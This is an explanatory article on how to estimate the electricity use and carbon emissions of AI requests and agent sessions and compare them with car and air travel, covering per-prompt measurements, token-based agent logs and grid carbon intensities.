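# Comparing the carbon footprint of AI use with driving and flying

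## The quantities involved and the three levels of comparison

Running an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes electricity, and most of the world's grids still get part of their electricity from coal or gas. The resulting greenhouse gas emissions are the carbon footprint of AI use. Few people can picture a gram or a tonne of gas, so analysts, companies and journalists convert footprints into more familiar quantities, such as miles in a car, cars on the road for a year, or seats on a transatlantic flight.

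People were comparing AI's emissions with those of cars before today's chatbots existed. In 2019 the computer scientist Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one unusually energy-intensive training procedure emitted about as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) recounts how readers then took this figure as typical of AI training, although the 2019 study also included training jobs that emitted less than 12 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Avoiding this kind of mistake takes a few units, one short calculation and some care in choosing which two things to compare.

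### Energy and emissions

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 10-watt bulb uses one watt-hour (Wh) in six minutes. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills. A thousand kWh make a megawatt-hour (MWh), and a billion kWh make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for whole countries and industries.

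Power and energy are easy to confuse in news about AI because developers announce their sites by power capacity. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) puts a large data centre at 100 megawatts, about the average draw of 100,000 households. Running at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 876,000 MWh, or a little under 0.9 TWh. A site with the same capacity that averaged half that load would use half as much energy. Capacity alone is therefore not enough to calculate a site's energy use or its carbon emissions.

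Carbon dioxide (CO2) is the main greenhouse gas from burning fuel, but power stations, gas wells and car engines also release methane and nitrous oxide. Carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e) combines all three gases on one scale according to their warming effect, usually over 100 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has an online calculator that converts emissions into equivalents such as cars and homes. According to the calculator's *Frequent Questions* page, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of CO2e and a tonne of nitrous oxide as 265. An earlier set of values used 25 and 298, so a CO2e total can change slightly even when the emissions are the same.

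Carbon intensity, the grams of CO2 or CO2e that a power supply emits per kilowatt-hour, is used to convert electricity use into emissions. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) uses values of 41 grams for France, 384 for the United States and 671 for India. The same computation therefore has about sixteen times the footprint at India's average carbon intensity as at France's.

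### What a footprint counts

An AI model has two main stages, training and inference. In training, developers fit the model to a large body of data, which can take weeks of computing. In inference, the finished model answers requests. A request, or prompt, is one input and the answer it returns. Training happens once per model, or at intervals, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, report that inference may make up more than 90 per cent of the computing over a language model's life. In agentic use, a model works through many steps and tool calls for each instruction a person types, so one visible request can involve many rounds of inference.

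Nearly all of this happens in data centres, buildings full of servers and the equipment that keeps them running. Servers use around 60 per cent of a modern data centre's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5 per cent and networking up to 5 per cent. Cooling's share ranges from about 7 per cent in efficient, very large sites to over 30 per cent in less efficient company sites.

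Engineers sum up the overhead in a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE): all the energy a facility uses, divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A perfect facility would score 1. The industry average in 2026 was 1.52, as the operators' survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) found, while new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. Kim and colleagues write the energy of a computing job as

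energy = power of the equipment × running time × PUE

so that servers drawing one kilowatt for one hour cost 1.52 kWh at the average site and 1.3 kWh or less at a good new one. An estimate that leaves the ratio out has measured the chips and missed the building.

Whether to include the building is one of many choices that set the system boundary, the list of stages and components that a footprint counts. Operational emissions come from the energy used to run something, and embodied emissions come from making it. The things made are chips, servers and buildings for AI, and vehicles and aircraft for transport. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), for example, lists inference and everything needed to deliver it, a share of the hardware's manufacturing emissions spread over its useful life, and training as a separate item.

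Spreading one-off costs over later use takes a formula, and Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, supply one. Put in terms of a single request, it reads:

footprint per request = inference + (hardware time used ÷ hardware lifespan) × embodied emissions + (experiments + training) ÷ all requests over the model's life

The last term, the share of training emissions assigned to each request, shrinks as people use the model more. Nobody knows the total use until the model is retired, so any per-request figure that includes training relies on a forecast of that use.

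Boundaries matter as much for driving and flying. A figure for a car may cover only its exhaust emissions, or also refining the petrol, or building the car as well. Life cycle assessment measures a product's impact from raw material to disposal. Its international standard, ISO 14044, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Environmental Management — Life Cycle Assessment — Requirements and Guidelines* (2009), lets analysts leave out a stage only if that does not significantly change the overall conclusions, and they must disclose the omission. Published AI figures often fall short of this. Fernandez and colleagues point out that the per-request energy figures from OpenAI and Google are hard to compare because the workloads behind them are unclear. They also attribute order-of-magnitude gaps between estimates of AI's water use partly to whether the estimates included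 water used off-site.

### From electricity to miles

Transport emissions can be given per vehicle-kilometre or per passenger-kilometre. UNECE (2005), the UN's economic commission for Europe, defines a vehicle-kilometre as the movement of one vehicle over one kilometre. Eurostat's *Glossary:Passenger-kilometre* defines a passenger-kilometre as the transport of one passenger over one kilometre. Two people in a car for 10 kilometres make 10 vehicle-kilometres and 20 passenger-kilometres, so the emissions per passenger-kilometre are half those per vehicle-kilometre. Analysts usually give car emissions per vehicle and flight emissions per passenger. The two units match for someone driving alone, but for a family of four, comparing the car's figure with that for one plane seat makes the car's emissions per person look four times as high as they are.

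With these quantities in hand, the conversion takes two lines:

emissions (g CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (g CO2e per kWh)

equivalent (miles) = emissions (g CO2e) ÷ transport factor (g CO2e per mile)

The transport factor is the emissions from one unit of travel, such as a mile, a passenger-kilometre or a whole flight. The average US passenger car emits about 400 grams of CO2 per mile from its exhaust, according to the EPA. At the US average of 384 grams, one kilowatt-hour is equivalent to 384 ÷ 400 = 0.96 miles of driving, or roughly one mile. At the French average it is a tenth of a mile, and at the Indian average it is 1.7 miles. This comparison slightly overstates AI's emissions relative to driving, because the electricity figures cover the life cycle of the power supply and the car figure covers only the exhaust.

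A published case follows the same steps at a larger scale. Rottenberg and colleagues use an outside estimate that training GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, used 7,200 MWh and emitted 3,088 tonnes of CO2e, which implies a carbon intensity of 429 grams per kilowatt-hour. They assume that a long flight emits 148 grams per passenger-kilometre, or 1.63 tonnes per passenger over the 11,000 kilometres from Beijing to New York. The training emissions therefore equal those of about 1,900 passengers. They also convert the total into 617 years of an average person's emissions at 4.7 tonnes a year, but the correct result is 657. Dividing by a rounded 5 tonnes would give 617. The error is minor, and readers can find it only because every factor is given.

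Some equivalents, such as "miles driven", are simply amounts, while others assume a period of time. "Cars on the road" relies on a car-year, the assumed annual emissions of one car. EPA puts this at 4.6 tonnes of CO2, based on 11,500 miles a year, 22.2 miles per gallon and 8,887 grams of CO2 per gallon of petrol. These figures reflect American driving, and EPA warns that many of its calculator's equivalents will not be accurate elsewhere.

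### Three levels of comparison

The same two lines of arithmetic serve three quite different comparisons.

A per-unit comparison compares one request with one mile driven or one flight. It helps in judging whether a single act is worth worrying about, and an ordinary text request, which takes a few tenths of a watt-hour by the companies' own figures, plainly is not. But the ratio leaves out how often people do either thing. EPA's typical car covers about 31 miles a day, while a person may send no requests or several hundred.

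Comparing a person's yearly AI use with their yearly travel takes frequency into account and helps them decide what to change first. Rottenberg and colleagues estimate that a light daily routine of emails, summaries and short chats uses a few tens of watt-hours, compared with the 19 kWh that Belgium uses per person per day. They conclude that swapping an electric car for a bicycle would save far more than giving up the chatbot. AI's share of a person's electricity use also varies by country. According to Sustainability by Numbers' *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, 100 prompts a day come to 0.9 per cent of electricity use per person in the United States but around 2 per cent in Britain, where people use about a third as much electricity.

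*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) estimates that a heavy user who gave a model 100 complex problems every day would cause about 40 kilograms of CO2e a month, about 5 per cent of an average European's emissions. Over a year that is 480 kilograms, about as much as driving 1,200 miles at EPA's exhaust figure. A heavy user who drives an average distance would still do better to cut car emissions first. For someone who neither drives nor flies, AI might be one of the larger sources left to cut.

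An aggregate comparison sets the emissions of all AI against those of a whole transport sector, such as aviation. Grid planners and legislators can use it to see how large the AI industry is and, if the comparison is repeated over the years, how fast it is growing.

Multiplying a figure from one level to estimate the next can give badly wrong results, as Garland and Heneghan show with a model of AI use at Australian universities. Most requests in the model use little energy and a few use a lot: the top tenth take 58 per cent of the energy, and the mean request uses 2.7 times as much as the median, the one in the middle of the ranking. Companies tend to publish medians. A newspaper article used such a median to liken 100 questions to heating a burrito, but the expected energy for 100 calls drawn from the modelled mix is 2.7 times what that method gives. Agents also make calls that no user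 sees. Multiplying the median by the number of visible prompts understates a university's total by a factor of 3.4 at present, and by about 15 in a scenario for 2030 with heavy agentic use. The exact factors are uncertain because Garland and Heneghan assumed the mix of tasks and did not measure it. It is much more certain that the method gives too low a total, since any distribution with a few very large values has a mean above its median.

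A sector's total also includes activities other than chats. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, which is under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. The rest includes training, video generation, agents working for businesses and a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. Dividing the total by the number of users would therefore assign each of them a share of activities they had no part in.

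The levels can move in opposite directions. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, because more people used AI and used it for more energy-intensive tasks. Projections that hold either energy per task or the amount of use constant therefore go wrong. In Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*, the computing researcher David Mytton warns against multiplying today's energy per query by the expected growth in use.

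A person can consistently believe that a single request is trivial and that the industry deserves scrutiny. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, holds both views. It sees little sense in discouraging citizens from using ChatGPT on environmental grounds and would rather they insulated their homes. But it also says that the climate impact of developing the models is largely unknown and that companies may have to be made to disclose it.

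### Relative size and relative worth

A car journey and a chatbot's answer serve different functions, so no single functional unit covers both. Under ISO 14044, every life cycle assessment starts from a functional unit, which is a measured amount of the service a product delivers, and comparisons between systems must rest on the same function. UTC's *Functional unit and reference flow*, a French university's course page, gives "dry a pair of hands" as a unit for comparing methods of hand drying and "Move a person 10km" as one for transport. A paper towel and a hot-air dryer can be compared using the first unit because both dry hands.

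Comparing AI with driving therefore measures their relative emissions, not whether either was worthwhile. If a request is equivalent to a thousandth of a mile of driving, it causes a thousandth of the emissions from driving one mile. A request that small can still be wasteful, and a drive to hospital isn't a poor choice just because it emits more than a month of chatting with an AI.

A request is also a less uniform unit than a mile, since it may be for a synonym or for a working program. Garland and Heneghan caution that, unless the task is held constant, a weaker model can look more efficient because it does less useful work.

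The calculation accounts for what the activities are worth only where one replaces the other. Rottenberg and colleagues mention a video call that replaces a flight to a meeting abroad. Both options serve the same function, holding the meeting, so the difference between their footprints is a real saving if the traveller would otherwise have flown.

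## Estimating the energy used by one AI request

Published estimates for one text answer range from less than 0.1 Wh to about 7 Wh, and an AI agent can use hundreds of watt-hours on a single instruction. The estimates vary partly because requests differ in length and difficulty, and partly because the estimation methods differ. Only the company that runs a model can meter its servers, so everyone else has to infer the energy from the length of an answer, the time it took or the price the company charged.

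Most of the methods count tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. A model reads its input many tokens at a time but writes its answer one token after another, so an output token generally takes more energy than an input token. Some models also write out reasoning before they answer, and those tokens use energy even if the user never sees them.

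### Google's measurement

Google has published the most detailed measurement by an operator. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They listed every model behind the app, including the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts, and matched each one to the machines that ran it. They then measured energy at the machines' power supplies for a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts in that time.

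Accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's calculations, used 0.14 Wh of the total. The host computers' processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for surges in traffic and equipment failures, used 0.02 Wh, and cooling, power conversion and other overhead in the building used 0.02 Wh. A test of a single busy server would not count the energy used by idle machines.

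Elsworth and colleagues also repeated the calculation using the method of a typical benchmark, counting only the accelerators and only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. This gave 0.10 Wh. Their main estimate, for the same product in the same month, was 2.4 times as high because it included more of the energy use and more of the data centres.

Even the fuller figure leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and the networks that carry a prompt to Google. The team also left out traffic inside the data centre, which they judged negligible for text. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* points out that Google gave no number to support this judgement. It also notes that Google's paper does not precisely define a prompt and covers only text in the Gemini app, so it excludes image and video generation, the AI answers in Google Search and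 the models that Google sells to other businesses. A footnote in Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), similarly warns that the result does not represent every text prompt in the app or predict future performance.

Within those limits, 0.24 Wh is strong evidence. It rests on metered energy and counted prompts, where most other estimates have to assume both.

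### OpenAI's figure and outside reconstructions

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his personal blog that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton reproduces the passage in full in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*. Altman did not explain how the figure was calculated. He did not say which models it covered, how long the queries were, whether it included cooling and idle machines, or whether "average" meant the mean or the median.

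The number was also soon outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later, and outside estimates cited in BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* suggested that it used up to 8.6 times as much energy per query as GPT-4. OpenAI did not publish its own figure for GPT-5.

AI companies' disclosure of energy use hardly improved in 2026. OpenAI's help page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025, last updated June 2026) still relies on an outside estimate for an older model and says that energy benchmarks for the company's proprietary models "aren’t yet published". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, according to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026).

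The outside estimate on OpenAI's page comes from *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* by Epoch AI, a research group. The group estimated that a typical query to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, used roughly 0.3 Wh. It assumed that the model uses about 100 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for each token, and that a typical answer is 500 tokens long.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where such a number comes from. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so the answer takes

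500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak. Text generation uses chips inefficiently. If it runs at a tenth of the peak rate, an answer that takes 100 trillion operations occupies one chip for one second. If the chip and its share of the server and building draw one kilowatt, the answer uses 1,000 joules, or 0.28 Wh.

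Any error in the figures used in the calculation carries over to the estimate. A model with twice as many active parameters, or an answer twice as long, takes about twice the energy. Long inputs also increase energy use. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) lists Epoch AI's estimates for the same model: 2.5 Wh for a query with about 10,000 tokens of input and 40 Wh for one with about 100,000.

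Epoch AI wrote its analysis partly to replace an older figure of 3 Wh per query, which still circulates. The researcher Alex de Vries calculated that figure in 2023, assuming an earlier generation of chips and a model with 175 billion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate is a tenth as large, which it attributes to better models and hardware since early 2023 and to an overly high token count in the original estimate.

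Other reconstructions give similar figures. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) cites a median of 0.34 Wh that Felipe Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft Research calculated for very large models. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives Epoch AI's newer estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 Wh for a short text request is therefore reasonably well supported. Because all of these estimates describe much the same kind of request, their agreement is little evidence about other kinds.

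### Benchmarks and life-cycle tools

A benchmark team downloads models whose files are public, runs them on its own hardware and measures the power draw. One such benchmark, the AI Energy Score, sends every model one request at a time, which makes the comparison between models fair. Commercial services instead process many requests together in a batch. The chip can then fetch the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch, which cuts the energy used per request.

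Elsworth and colleagues compared two sets of measurements for the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implied about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other about 0.28 Wh. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports Oviedo and colleagues' conclusion that benchmarks run outside commercial conditions overstate inference energy by a factor of 4 to 20.

Many benchmarks also err in the opposite direction because they count only the energy used by graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of accelerator. Google's breakdown implies that total energy use is about 1.7 times the accelerator figure. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie allows for a total of up to twice the GPU figure, because GPUs use 50 to 60 per cent of the energy in very large data centres. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

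Energy use is harder to estimate for closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, because outsiders cannot run them on their own machines. *How Hungry is AI?*, published by Jegham and colleagues in May 2025, applies one method to many of these models. It combines public data on how fast each commercial service responds, a statistical inference about the hardware behind it, and multipliers for each company's data centres. It estimates that the most energy-intensive models use more than 29 Wh for a long prompt.

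That method can compare companies that publish no energy figures, but its absolute values look high. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that it gives 1.6 to 2.2 Wh for a medium-length Gemini prompt, seven to nine times Google's measured median. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in energy use, since a medium-length prompt in a test can be longer than the median prompt in the app. Batching and other techniques that outsiders cannot observe probably explain much of the rest.

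EcoLogits is a life-cycle tool for estimating the environmental impact of requests to commercial models. It predicts GPU energy from the number of output tokens, using a statistical fit to benchmark results, then adds energy for the host computer and data centre overhead. Its emissions estimates also include a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. Elsworth and colleagues report that the EcoLogits calculator gave 1.83 to 6.95 Wh for an answer of only 50 tokens. Per output token, even the lower figure is about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate, although the models may differ. Anyone using such a tool should record its version and the model selected, because newer settings can give far lower results.

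### Why a median hides heavy use

Google's team chose the median because energy per prompt is skewed, partly by small groups of prompts that have very high token counts or go to models that few people use.

Their median is unusual, though. The team first calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted prompts up the ranking until they reached the halfway point, and published the average for the model that served that prompt. The result doesn't reflect differences between prompts to the same model, and it wouldn't change if the models ranked above that one used ten times as much energy.

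The mean and median can differ far more than they do in Garland and Heneghan's model of universities. Suppose a person makes ten requests in a day: seven short questions at 0.3 Wh each, two questions about long documents at 2.5 Wh each, and one agent task at 50 Wh. The median is 0.3 Wh because most of the requests are short questions. The total is 2.1 + 5 + 50 = 57.1 Wh, so the mean is 5.7 Wh, 19 times the median. Multiplying the median by ten would give 3 Wh and miss about 95 per cent of the energy. If the agent task used 100 Wh instead, the mean would rise to 10.7 Wh but the median would not change.

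To calculate total energy use, an analyst needs the mean or separate figures for each kind of request. Google has the total energy and the number of prompts, so it must be able to calculate a mean, but it did not publish one. Mytton suggests that Google publish the 90th and 99th percentiles and the energy per token, which would show how much energy the most demanding requests use.

### Agents

A coding agent might list the files in a project, read some, edit one, run a test and read the error message. Each step involves another call to the model. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives a range of 5 to more than 50 calls per request. The calls are also long, because the agent resends the accumulated history each time. The instructions and built-in tool descriptions in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code came to almost 20,000 tokens before Couch, who works in software, had typed a word.

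The IEA compares agents with simple text generation using AI Energy Score data. A medium-sized model used 0.05 Wh for a text answer and a large one 0.31 Wh, while an agent that reasons before each step used 50 Wh. A reasoning model that makes only one call and an agent that works without reasoning each used about 1 to 8 Wh. All of these values cover GPUs only. The IEA estimated the agent values by scaling up the measured energy of one open model, assuming that a task takes four to six calls in a row. It did not meter any agents, so these values are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates. Ritchie doubles the 50 Wh to 100 Wh to cover the rest of the data centre, so 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh.

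Token counts from real tasks provide a firmer starting point. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) reports a trial in which three models tried to fix about 50 software bugs from a standard test, with energy estimated using EcoLogits-type factors. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, used about 2.3 Wh per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex 29 Wh and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 42 Wh. The small model fixed only a quarter of the bugs, while GPT-5.3-codex fixed 81 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 69 per cent. Per bug fixed, the three models used roughly 9, 36 and 60 Wh, so the relative gap is narrower but the order is the same.

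These figures are lower bounds because Ruf and colleagues counted only output tokens, although input made up more than 99 per cent of all tokens in the coding tasks. An input token needs much less energy than an output token, so the true totals are not a hundred times higher, but the study does not show how much higher they are.

#### Two users' logs

Claude Code keeps a record of every model call on the user's computer, with the number of tokens of each kind. Users can therefore count their tokens exactly, and only the energy per token remains an estimate. Couch used this record in January 2026. He started from Epoch AI's 40 Wh for a query with about 100,000 input tokens and 530 output tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, and he assumed that energy follows the same ratio. With token counts in millions, this gives

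energy per million input tokens = 40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh

and about 1,950 Wh per million output tokens.

Most of an agent's input is text that it has already processed. The provider caches the intermediate results so the model doesn't have to repeat the calculation. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for reading cached tokens, and Couch again assumed that energy use is proportional to price, which gives 39 Wh per million cached tokens. His median session had 24 calls, five of them typed messages, and 592,439 tokens. It used an estimated 41 Wh, or about 8 Wh per typed message. His median working day came to 1,300 Wh, equal to about 32 median sessions, which suggests that a few long sessions account for much of his use.

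Couch acknowledges that his method is rough. Prices reflect business strategy as well as electricity costs, and the Epoch AI estimate was for GPT-4o, while he mostly used Claude Opus 4.5. As a check, he calculated that if Anthropic spent all its revenue on computing at his ratio of energy to dollars, it would need about 85 megawatts for inference. An Epoch AI researcher had estimated more than 80 megawatts.

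The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a larger version of the exercise in the summer of 2026 and published it in The Climate Brink. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of the tokens were cached text that the agent reread, and only 0.4 per cent were output. His central estimate of the energy used is 170 kWh in total (range 70 to 330 kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt (range 60 to 290 Wh). The same number of chatbot prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh.

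Hausfather tried three sets of factors for converting tokens into energy, taken from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Couch, and claude-carbon, a tool that infers energy from prices. The three sets are not fully independent, because Couch and claude-carbon both put the energy used by a cached token at about a tenth of that used by a fresh one. Hausfather uses the same ratio for his central estimate and tests values from 1 to 25 per cent.

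The table applies Couch's factors to Hausfather's token mix to show how much the energy estimate depends on that assumption. It treats all tokens other than cached reads and output as newly written to the cache, and Couch assigns these 490 Wh per million.

| Kind of token | Share of 3.2 billion tokens | Wh per million tokens | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the cache | 96% | 39 | 120 |
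| Newly written to the cache | 3.6% | 490 | 56 |
| Output | 0.4% | 1,950 | 25 |
| Total | 100% | | 201 |

The text Hausfather could read accounts for an eighth of the energy, and re-reading cached tokens accounts for more than half. The total would fall to about 93 kWh if a cached token took 1 per cent of the energy of a fresh one, and rise to about 380 kWh if it took 25 per cent. Operators could narrow this range considerably by publishing the energy used by a cached read.

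The median session used 41 Wh in Couch's log and about 600 Wh in Hausfather's, mainly because the two worked differently. Hausfather's median session used around ten million tokens, often with several agents running at once on large data analyses. The energy per token was similar, at about 69 Wh per million tokens in Couch's median session and 53 Wh across Hausfather's eight weeks. Hausfather's heaviest day came to 11 kWh, more than a third of what an average US home uses in a day.

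Figures per token, like figures per prompt, need to be compared with care. Hausfather mentions a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 Wh for a Claude Opus session of 100,000 tokens. That is 4,590 Wh per million tokens, more than 60 times the rate in Couch's log. Much of such a gap can arise because the figures count different kinds of tokens, since Couch's rate for output is 50 times his rate for cached text.

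Counting and unit errors can also distort estimates. Claude Code logs each response as several lines, each repeating the token total for the whole response, so adding up the lines overstates use by a factor of about 2.2. Hausfather also found that Claude, which he used for the analysis, had at first doubled his total by counting duplicate files. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* later reported his result as a median of 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt, when it was a mean of 150 watt-hours. At 150 kWh each, his prompts would have used about 170,000 kWh, as much as 16 average US homes use in a year.

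Neither Hausfather nor Couch is a typical user. Hausfather places himself well into the upper tail of AI use, along with software engineers and data analysts. His 150 Wh is good evidence that intensive agentic use takes hundreds of times the energy of a chat, but it is probably too high for the average agent request, which might be closer to Couch's 8 Wh. For agents, an estimate based on tokens or hours of work will usually be more reliable than one based on prompts.

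### Images and video

There is less evidence for other media. The IEA says that a high-resolution image may take ten times the energy of a short text query, and a video hundreds to thousands of times, depending on its length and resolution. If a text query uses 0.3 Wh, an image would use about 3 Wh and a video tens to hundreds of watt-hours. Ritchie found no good data on the energy per video or on how many videos people generate. A comparison should therefore either state the video model, resolution and length in seconds, or leave video out.

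### How quickly the figures expire

Google's median energy per request fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* says energy fell by a factor of 47, but that figure is for emissions from purchased electricity.

Multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh for the median Gemini prompt in May 2024. This is more than twice the old 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT, which many people now cite as an exaggeration. Google's figure does not confirm the ChatGPT estimate, because the two products are different, but it does show that several watt-hours was a plausible value for a text prompt at the time.

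Part of the fall may also come from a change in which model answers the median prompt. If Google moved most of its users to a smaller model, the median would drop even if no individual model had become more efficient. Google's engineers describe using the output of larger models to train smaller ones that need less computation to run. The saving for the user is real either way, but it isn't necessarily a 33-fold gain in the efficiency of any one model.

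The IEA reports that energy per task has fallen tenfold a year. Hardware accounts for only a small part of this, since leading chips have improved their performance per watt by 30 to 40 per cent a year. The computing needed for a given level of language ability has halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Together, these two trends would cut energy per task by a little under fourfold a year. The rest must come from other changes, such as batching, caching and lower-precision arithmetic.

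Dividing an old figure by ten for each year that has passed would be a mistake, because the tenfold fall applies to a task that stays the same, and companies have used much of the efficiency gain to offer larger models that do more computation on each request. Applied to Google's 0.24 Wh, that rule would give about 0.016 Wh by July 2026, but Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot in that month is 0.6 Wh. Even if half of this were energy for developing the model, the rest would be nearly 20 times the rule's prediction. An estimate for late 2026 should start from a recent measurement or token count for the same kind of request. If only an older figure exists, it should be given with its date and a wide range.

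## Converting AI electricity into emissions

A request's emissions are its energy use multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity. The choice of intensity can matter more than the energy estimate. Google measured the median Gemini prompt at 0.24 Wh and reports emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2e. The same amount of electricity would emit about 0.002 grams on Sweden's grid and 0.13 grams on Poland's.

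### One prompt on different grids

A grid's carbon intensity depends mainly on how much coal and gas its power stations burn. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) matches the world's AI data centres to the grids that supply them. It cites averages of about 7 grams per kilowatt-hour for Sweden, 43 for France and 554 for Poland, and a range of 110 to 514 across US subregions. The table also includes 2025 averages from the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) and shows each value multiplied by 0.00024 kWh.

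| Grid | Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions of a 0.24 Wh prompt (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7 | 0.002 |
| France | 43 | 0.010 |
| Cleanest US subregion | 110 | 0.026 |
| European Union | 170 | 0.041 |
| World | 435 | 0.104 |
| Most carbon-intensive US subregion | 514 | 0.123 |
| China | 530 | 0.127 |
| Poland | 554 | 0.133 |
| India | 695 | 0.167 |

The prompt's emissions vary nearly fivefold within the United States alone, so a national average is a poor estimate when the data centre's location is known. Users rarely know which data centre processed their prompt, so an average is the best estimate available to them.

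Carbon intensities also go out of date, some much faster than others. According to Xie and colleagues, Britain's fell from 419 to 124 grams over the past decade, while India's fell only from 779 to 710. A calculator that still used the old British value would overstate emissions by a factor of 3.4. The IEA expects the world average to reach 360 grams by 2030, which would reduce the prompt's emissions to 0.086 grams even if its energy use stayed the same.

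### What Google's 0.03 grams contains

Dividing 0.03 grams by 0.24 Wh gives 125 grams per kilowatt-hour. That is below the EU average, although most of Google's electricity comes from more carbon-intensive grids in North America. The figure is low because Google subtracts its purchases of clean power. It also includes some emissions from hardware, so the figure for electricity alone would be even lower.

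Elsworth and colleagues give the two parts as 0.023 grams from electricity and 0.010 grams from other sources, chiefly the manufacture of chips and servers. For the electricity they used Google's factor for 2024. The grids that supplied the company averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, and Google subtracted 251 grams for carbon-free power it had bought, leaving 94. With and without the subtraction, the electricity for the prompt emits:

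0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh = 0.023 g

0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh = 0.083 g

The two reported parts add up to 0.033 grams, which Google rounds to 0.03. Without the rounding, the implied intensity would be 138 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 125. Neither number is the carbon intensity of a real grid, and using either to convert another company's energy figure would assume that company has the same power contracts and hardware as Google.

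A common emission factor for data centres in general is 396 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) derives it from IEA estimates for 2024 by dividing 182 million tonnes of CO2 by 460 TWh of electricity. At this rate, the prompt emits 0.095 grams, about three times Google's figure. The factor excludes emissions from making hardware and from running backup generators (IEA, *AI and climate change*). It also gives no credit for clean-power contracts, because the IEA's fuel mix reflects the electricity that data centres consume (Gabbatiss, 2025, *AI*, Carbon Brief).

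The figure of 396 grams per kilowatt-hour is slightly too low for a metered prompt. According to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, power plants generated the 460 TWh for data centres, and some of it was presumably lost before reaching them. The IEA puts data centres' consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent from 2024, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. Dividing the same emissions by 415 TWh gives 439 grams per kilowatt-hour consumed, or 0.105 grams for the prompt.

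An American company's chatbot probably runs on somewhat cleaner electricity than that. De Vries-Gao divided companies' reported emissions by their electricity use, without crediting them for clean-power purchases. The results were between 320 and 350 grams per kilowatt-hour for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Tesla, and about 570 for Tencent and about 640 for Baidu, both Chinese companies. The figures cover whole companies, but data centres use 96 per cent of Google's electricity and 98 per cent of Meta's.

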